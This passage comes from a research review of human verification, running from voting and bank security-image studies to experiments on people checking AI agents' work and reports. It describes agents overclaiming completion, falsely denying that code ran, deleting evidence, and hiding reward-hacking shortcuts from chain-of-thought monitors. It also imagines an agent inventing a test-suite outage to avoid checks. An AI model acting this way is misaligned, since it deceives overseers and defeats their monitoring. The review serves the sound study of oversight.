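| Used their own account | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Played a role | 18 of 18 (100%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Played a role and read that security mattered | 17 of 17 (100%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Total | 58 of 60 (97%) | 30 of 57 (53%) |

The maintenance notice worked like verification prevention in the voting experiments, by replacing the check with an official-sounding explanation. Its advice to wait 24 hours would have given a thief a day to use the password before anyone complained. Customers already had instructions to stop in this situation, but nearly all followed the page instead.

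An AI agent could make a similar excuse by reporting that the test suite is down for an upgrade and that the reviewer should ask again if it is not back tomorrow. Test suites do break, so the excuse would be plausible. The reviewer can protect against it by deciding beforehand that no change goes live without a test run, whatever the reason.

Schechter and colleagues always gave an excuse for the missing picture, so their experiment can't show how much the excuse mattered. It also doesn't prove that the browser warning worked better than the missing picture, because everyone saw the warning last, after two other signs of trouble, and some may have grown suspicious by then.

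People who used their own accounts behaved more securely across the three attacks than those who played a role ($p = 0.037$). This suggests that mock elections may also underestimate how careful real voters would be. But the effect was small for the missing-picture attack, where only two people refused to log in, both using their own accounts.

The picture could also create false confidence. An attacker who relays messages between the customer and the real bank can fetch the correct picture and display it. Yet Bank of America told customers that if they recognized their picture, they would "know for sure" they were on its real website. One participant said he ignored the browser warning because he then saw the right picture.

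### Objections and a larger test

Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that the experiment exaggerated how often people ignore missing pictures. Participants may have wanted to please the researchers or finish the tasks, and they may have seen the researchers as authorities they should obey. Some of the most cautious people may also have dropped out. Three refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, and five said they had forgotten their login details, which may have been an excuse.

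The dropouts alone would not reverse the result. Even if all eight had used their own accounts and refused to enter their passwords after the notice, the share who entered them would still be 23 of 33, or 70%. The pressure to finish the tasks may have had a larger effect, but it is harder to measure.

Lee and Bauer addressed some of these objections in their 2013 paper, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*. They recruited 482 people online, who took part from their own computers. Most logged in to a simulated bank five times over at least five days, and their pay was the amount the bank "deposited" in their accounts. At each login, a message told them not to enter the password if they didn't recognize their picture. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture.

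Overall, 352 of the 482 (73%) entered their passwords during the five minutes the picture was missing. That is lower than the 92% in the classroom, but most people still accepted the excuse. A few participants said they would have been more careful with a real account. On the other hand, anyone who left for an unrelated reason and returned after five minutes counted as resisting the attack.

Lee and Bauer also tested ways to make people pay more attention to the picture:

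| What people did or saw at normal logins | Entered password when the picture was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary picture | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Picture nine times larger | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| Blinking picture | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| Had to click on the picture | 29 of 39 (74%) |
| Had to copy a random word from the picture | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Had to copy the picture's caption | 30 of 43 (70%) |
| Uploaded their own blinking picture and had to click on it | 29 of 39 (74%) |

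Only the blinking picture produced a statistically significant improvement ($p = 0.044$), and that result is weak. The researchers compared 11 versions with the ordinary one, so there was a good chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. The version that combined blinking with two other features also did no better than the ordinary picture. Doubling people's pay or warning them about attacks on banks made no significant difference.

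Lee and Bauer describe a study by Herzberg and Margulies in which clicking on the picture had looked more promising. About 60% of users detected fake login pages. But the participants were computer science students who knew attacks were coming and could earn bonus points for catching them, and the researchers excluded the 26% who did not try.

Copying a word or caption did not significantly help either. Copying a code between phones protects people well in theory because a phone that receives the wrong code won't connect, but a fake bank page can leave out the copying step. Lee and Bauer suggest that people who found the copying annoying may even have been glad to skip it. Similarly, a required check on an agent's work is useful only if software outside the agent's control blocks the change until someone completes the check.

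## Experiments on people checking AI agents

The voters and bank customers in the earlier experiments knew what result they wanted, and most had only two short things to compare. People who review an AI agent's work often have to decide what the right result is and which test would reveal an error. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how well people do this, using planted errors or the AI's own mistakes. No agent in these experiments wrote its instructions to mislead anyone, so people would probably do worse against a deceptive system.

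### Errors that pass the supplied checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. For each function, participants read a brief, had the agent write the code, and ran supplied checks, which had to pass before the participant could hand the function over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the checks fail in two others, and contained an error that the checks did not cover in the remaining two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

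One task closely resembled the shop's refund function. The code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example in the brief might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that passed the checks (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished function at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far people got:

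| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more errors without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.)

Very few people skipped checking altogether, unlike the many voters who never looked at their printed ballots. The biggest drop was between the first two rows of the table. Many people reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Choosing a useful test was the hardest step, and it is the step an agent takes over when it supplies the procedure.

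In this experiment, the interface supplied a notice that checks existed and one procedure for running them. Participants could check the code against the researchers' brief, run it on their own inputs, and correct errors themselves. The agent supplied part of the check only when asked, as when one participant had it write the tests. The shop's reviewer was in a worse position because the agent had also written the expected refunds.

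Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three functions. People then fixed 18 of 35 of these errors, up from 10 of 36. They did extra checking about as often as before but recognized far more of the errors. Practice may explain part of the gain. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent making the correction, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped people catch the errors they missed. Skill seemed to matter too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

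A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden error came immediately after one whose checks had failed, people fixed 12 of 24 errors. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.046$), but the 11 tasks came from only six people. Overall, people caught 39% of the hidden errors that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one, so there is little sign of a lasting benefit.

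### Displays of the agent's steps and assumptions

Participants in that experiment had a brief to check the code against. In three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 people, participants relied much more on the interface for the material they needed to check the agent's work. Their system, Magentic-UI, shows the agent's plan, its actions, screenshots and a final answer. Users can scroll through all of this, but it is long, and the agent wrote the text.

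In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of the agent's work. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a paragraph linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can still make mistakes such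 as misreading a price.

The third study made a fairer comparison. Participants judged some answers with the ordinary display and others with one that also showed requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant screenshots. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | With requirements and assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognized wrong answers | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Accepted right answers | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
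| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when recognizing a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts follow from the published averages.)

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting right answers. They recognized the same number of wrong answers as before, though they did so faster, and they were more confident when they missed one. All these differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants, and the confidence interval for the last one barely excludes zero.

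The researchers marked each requirement by hand with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick, which looked like the result of a check.

Participants could also check the facts independently on any website. Many did the task themselves, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

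The list of assumptions is more useful than the ticks because it can show a reviewer what to question. For example, the agent had assumed that the aquarium's visitors lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. In the first study, only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other by watching at the right moment. A list could show the assumption to everyone if whoever writes the list recognizes it as an assumption.

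### Dangerous commands among routine ones

An approval prompt is much less demanding, because the person has only one command to judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of these prompts. Auto mode replaces most of the approval prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a classifier that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

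Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

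| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

(The two numbers on the diagonal from 137 to 110 follow from the published totals.)

If the tester and the classifier had each been able to stop commands in this test, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

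The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The voting experiments couldn't show whether people keep reading a prompt they see many times, but this drop suggests that they don't. However, careless testers may have clicked through more prompts than careful ones, which would explain some of the drop.

The prompt gave the testers the notice, showed them the command and included a button for refusing it, but they had to rely on their own knowledge to recognize danger. Their failures had nothing to do with false instructions, since the dangerous command was in plain view.

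One reason for caution is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Another is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving everything. In the experiment with missing bank pictures, people were somewhat more careful with their own accounts.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The comparison shows that the testers were hardly a safeguard, but it is weaker evidence of how well the classifier would work in daily use.

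Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

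Automated checkers can also find errors in finished code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a test of AI review agents on real bugs from past projects. The best agent caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged, and 64% of those that human reviewers had missed and people found only after the merge. The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. An AI reviewer would still need the shop's policy to find the error in the refund function.

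### Suggested checks that were wrong

The agent's test for day 35 expected the wrong refund, and the reviewer had not looked at it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice such a fault when they do look. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. AI models had written the assertions, and about half of those shown were wrong. Participants were to assume that the function was correct.

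The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones, a difference of only 23 percentage points. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers did no better.

One function returns the numbers that two lists share, without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return a single 1, but the wrong assertion required two 1s. Only 10% of the people who saw that assertion recognized it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

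Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Accurate comments did not improve people's judgments. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but people did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones. They were also significantly more confident with an incomplete comment than with none.

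All the functions were correct, so this experiment shows how often people accept a bad check but not how often a bad check makes them approve bad code. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several years old, and the researchers picked functions for which the models had written both a correct and a wrong assertion. Newer models probably write fewer wrong assertions, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing the ones that remain.

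Experts in the subject can also miss errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos and reports a test in which experts reviewed its output. The experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output.

Errors close to the truth may be the most harmful. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), researchers planted several types of error in AI advice that people used to report illegal online content. Near-miss errors lowered people's accuracy the most, and advice that was entirely out of scope lowered it the least. An agent that counts 30 days from the wrong date makes a near-miss error.

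### Explanations that defend the answer

An agent's summary usually explains why the work is right, which can make an error harder to see. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an AI-written explanation.

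| What people could see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average time for a correct judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full article | 91% | 74% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages from the article | 84% | 81% | 33 seconds |
| An AI explanation | 98% | 40% | 25 seconds |

(The percentages are approximate and follow from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.)

The people given an AI explanation missed most of the errors, yet overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. It ranged from 81% to 86% because most answers were right, so accepting them was usually correct. A company that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy could easily overlook the missed errors.

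For the last group, the researchers prompted a different AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. But they told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", so participants had reason to think they were reading the result of an independent check.

This experiment doesn't show how much harm the explanation did on its own, because people who saw it could not open the article. They may have missed some errors because they had no source to compare with. But a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary is in the same position. The reference passages were the article's own text, selected by software that searched it for matching words.

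Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check an AI's answers themselves. Participants judged AI answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers recruited about 25 people for each version of the experiment and paid them a bonus for every correct judgment.

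| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An explanation arguing that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

(The percentages follow from the published accuracy figures.)

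Palod and colleagues found that the full reasoning and the one-sided explanation made people accept many more right answers but only slightly more wrong ones. The increases for wrong answers are small enough to be due to chance, so the results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, as the researchers emphasize, but their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with the full reasoning.

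Deliberately wrong explanations have clearer effects. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which people identified architectural styles with an AI system's help. Wrong explanations lowered their accuracy while they used the system and their performance when they later worked alone.

### Assistance that helped people check

AI assistance can improve human checking, especially when it helps people find evidence and leaves the verdict to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and the researchers showed different groups different parts of this output.

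On 280 sentences for which the assistant's verdict was uncertain, people without help were right 67% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73% of the time, a statistically significant improvement. When the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no measurable harm, since accuracy was 64% with them and 62% without them.

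Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict made the help less reliable. People reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was correct, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people who had no help, even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. In separate tests, a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The assistant chose the quotations, so it still influenced what people saw. But software confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, and people could follow links to the websites, so they had evidence that the assistant hadn't written. A coding agent could similarly help the shop's reviewer by quoting the relevant line of the refund policy, as long as the harness took the quotation from the original document.

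In a later round with the same pool of participants, who had gained experience, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The full output, with reasoning, verdict and a confidence score, made people less accurate. Help designed for beginners may therefore hinder experienced reviewers.

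Jain and colleagues also combined AI and human judgments by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using the majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. This produced 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. People can therefore improve on an AI system that is more accurate than they are if they judge the cases where it is weak. This works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and an agent that has misread a refund policy may be entirely confident.

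Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had less success with a wider range of questions. They showed people an AI model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. People mostly adopted correct suggestions and did not get much better at catching the model's errors.

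The researchers also tried splitting questions into smaller parts and asking people about the parts the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of knowledge, research and reading questions, but did not improve it on three sets about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that it didn't help there because the parts concerned the subject of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. Letting an AI system decide which questions a reviewer should ask is therefore risky even when, as here, the model has no reason to hide anything.

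### Who wrote the instructions

These experiments show that people often fail to think of the right test, accept wrong tests and trust one-sided explanations. But none of them varies who wrote the checking instructions while keeping the work the same, so they don't show how many more errors people would catch if a colleague, rather than the agent, told them what to check.

The closest research examines whether people check code differently when they believe AI wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence for changes written by AI than for those written by people. People may not do what they say they do, and the experiments the paper reviews had mixed results. In one, Singh and colleagues labeled proposed changes as written by a person or by AI and found no clear effect on whether 385 developers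 accepted them. In another, Tang and colleagues found that 28 students did some kinds of checking more thoroughly when they knew the code came from AI.

The voting experiments come closer in one respect, because they compared different printed instructions while a website gave false ones. But the better instructions also differed in content, so the experiments can't separate the effect of who wrote the instructions from the effect of what they advised.

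In a direct test, researchers could give every reviewer the same faulty refund function and the same policy. One group would get the agent's instructions for checking the function, another would get instructions from a colleague who had read the policy but not the code, and a third would get none. Two more groups could get identical instructions with different authors' names on them, to test whether the name alone matters.

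Such an experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. If reviewers caught 39% of errors with a colleague's instructions (the rate in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues) and 20% with the agent's, researchers would need about 90 reviewers in each group, each checking one function, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

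## Tests of how accurately AI systems describe their own work

If agents' reports were usually accurate, reviewers could rely on them more and design fewer tests of their own. Researchers can measure the reports' accuracy without human reviewers by comparing an agent's report with the files it changed and the commands it ran. In studies from 2026, the share of reports with a false or unsupported claim ranges from under 2% to more than a third, largely because some researchers checked the reports much more closely than others.

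### Descriptions of code changes

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the code:

$$s = 0.3s_s + 0.4s_f + 0.3s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, $s_f$ whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and $s_t$ whether the wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a mismatch. A description that gets zero for $s_f$, for example because it mentions tests when the agent changed no test files, can score at most 0.6.

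By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were mismatches, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified the faults in 432 descriptions they had judged at least partly wrong. The most common fault, found in 45%, was claiming a change the agent had not made.

The score is crude. In a test on 600 pull requests that people had also judged, 74% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches, and it caught only 55% of all the real mismatches. The refund agent's description would probably pass, since the agent did write a refund function and twelve tests.

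Project maintainers accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches and had only 3% of those accepted. For the other four agents, the published counts give acceptance rates of 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest, so the overall gap may overstate how often maintainers notice a bad description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and placeholder text, which suggests that some mismatches were unfinished drafts.

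Checking individual claims turns up far more problems. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents. They called a claim unfaithful if the record of the agent's work contradicted it or didn't fully support it. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37%).

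A report counted toward the 37% if it contained even one bad claim, and an unsupported claim may still turn out to be true, so the figure is not the share of claims that were false. In one typical case, an agent changed some code and, without confirming that the change worked, reported that the database tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine was discarding every database command.

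In a separate set of 339 claims that agents corrected or withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated the task's success. Dealing with a challenged report took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Software can find many of these claims if it has the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the earlier conversation and commands. It scored 93% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same AI model scored when given a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims. The detector would not help the refund reviewer with the claim that all twelve tests passed, because that claim was true.

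### Claims to have finished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler claim in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as a billing program or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report the scope of the review. All the files fit within each model's working memory. Software then checked whether text from every file had reached the agent. A single line from a file was enough, so an agent could skip most of the file and still get credit for it.

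The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed that their review was complete or did not mention the unopened files.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
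| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

An agent's claim of a complete review gives an overseer only limited evidence that it opened every file. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409, so at most 47% of such claims were true. Trusting the claim could also leave real faults undetected, since agents that made it falsely missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

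Developers have started to measure this too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of having completed a task in its system cards (published reports on model tests) for the Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents, the helpers it delegates work to, without verifying them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

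Agents did much better on some shorter tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which 14 agents, each a combination of model and harness, worked on small projects with a tempting shortcut that would make the job look finished. In 12 runs each, most agents never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. An agent with no such failures in 12 runs could still have a true failure rate of about one in five.

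*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) likewise reports only 13 confirmed overclaims by four coding agents, in an experiment whose main part had 504 steps. A search for test tampering found no newly skipped tests and no case in which the agent's version passed its own tests but failed the original ones. Short tasks may give agents fewer reasons to stop early, and so less to conceal.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. In four of those cases, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though with so few reports the true rate of contradicted admissions could still be as high as 13%.

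An accurate report can still leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real agent sessions, which averaged about 61 actions each. The agents' reports mentioned roughly one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to omit some detail, but these reports were no less detailed in sessions that later needed human correction, so readers could not treat a short report as a sign of trouble.

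### What text and records can prove

All these studies depend on records that the agent did not write. The harness can save each command and its output, and the operating system can save the history of each file. These records are evidence of different things:

| Material | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's final report | What the agent told the overseer | Whether it is true |
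| The model's written reasoning | What the model wrote while working, sometimes including a known failure | Whether it left something out |
| The harness's command log | Which commands ran and what they returned | Whether they tested the right thing |
| An independent file history | Which files changed and when | Why the agent changed them |
| Tests hidden from the agent | Whether the finished code passes them | Whether the agent knew about a fault |

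The history of the files is stronger evidence of what an agent did than their final state. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes projects in which a planted file had the same name as an ordinary software module, so agents ran the planted code by accident. In most final reports, the agents didn't mention the security problem, and in some they falsely denied that the code had run. In one trial, an agent deleted the marker file that the code had created, but an independent log still showed that the file had existed.

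A record of actions can also make an honest agent look dishonest. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a small model working on tasks that it could not pass without cheating, because the tests were contradictory. In 12 runs where the instructions did not forbid editing tests, the agent appeared to falsely claim completion nine times, judging by the record alone. In all nine cases, it had edited the contradictory test and disclosed this in its report. An overseer therefore needs to compare the report with the record to judge whether the agent was honest.

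*DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, counts a coding report as deceptive only if there is evidence that the agent knew about a failure, unfinished work or a skipped check and that its report contradicted what it knew. If the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, a later failure on hidden tests counts as an ordinary error.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Evidence of what a model knew often comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reported that leading models had little control over this text. That makes the text more useful as evidence, because it is harder for a model to hide things in reasoning it can't easily shape.

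Training can change how accurately a model describes its own work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that only satisfies the tests. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and produced no model that Google released.

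During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement even though the problem was getting worse.

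The penalty could have this effect without the model intending to hide anything. Training makes behavior that scores well more common. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it. If the shortcut still earns a reward, taking it without writing about it scores higher.

When a model leaves more of its shortcuts unmentioned, reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20% of tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. Among the solutions with no mention of a shortcut, 2.7% would contain one if the model left shortcuts unmentioned at the earlier rate, and 8.3% would at the later rate.

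In a comparable run that Google examined with the reasoning hidden from view, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Final reports have the same weakness if a grader rewards claims of success without checking them. Yang and colleagues cite an AI system that was trained to predict how software would respond to an agent and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised its scores from an AI judge but did not make the predictions more accurate.

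Written reasoning may become less useful even without a direct penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they call their measures imperfect.

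The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and all three improved.

### When agents check their own work

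Developers can also have agents check their work more before reporting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of doing this on seven coding models. Without prompting, agents rarely checked their work before editing again or finishing. They ran a recognizable check after only 6% to 14% of their rounds of editing, depending on the model.

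The researchers used tasks from two standard tests, Terminal-Bench (work done by typing commands) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs). The table gives the range of average changes in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points:

| Added check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost on Terminal-Bench, relative to no added check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to verify at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 times |
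| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 times |
| Completion gate, which sends the agent back to check when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 times for gates that reject the work |
| Review by a separate AI critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 times |

Agents usually obeyed a request to check their work, but they often checked the wrong thing. After one type of reminder, they ran commands within two turns at least 90% of the time. One agent confirmed that a document compiled but did not notice forbidden word changes. Another confirmed that a database query gave the right output but did not notice that it was too slow. Extra checking occasionally made the result worse. For example, one agent left its test content in the finished work and failed the task.

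The critic was a separate model that received the task, started without the agent's working memory and ran its own tests. In one case, an agent had translated an old COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one did not. The agent then fixed the error.

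With the best critic design, agents solved about 65% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 55%. The experiment measured this improvement in the work, but not whether the agents' reports became more accurate. If an agent reports every task as done, its reports are now correct somewhat more often, but the overseer still can't tell which tasks it failed.

The critic's findings could help with that, because a failed test distinguishes bad work from good. In this experiment, the findings went back to the agent for repair. A harness could also send them directly to the overseer, with the result of rerunning the failed test after the repair.

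Zhang and colleagues also compared critics that worked from the task requirements alone with critics that also used the agent's claims and assumptions. The requirements-only critics produced gains that were 1.0 to 1.5 points larger in three of four comparisons and 2.2 points smaller in the fourth. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that using the agents' claims and assumptions did any harm, but the test didn't include agents set up to mislead the critic.

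## How often people verify in practice and why they do not

A command log or a critic's test result can expose an inaccurate report only if somebody looks at it. Most of the experiments so far gave people a check, and many included instructions to carry it out. Real elections and the daily use of coding agents give a better idea of what people do when nobody tells them to check.

### Estonia's second-device check

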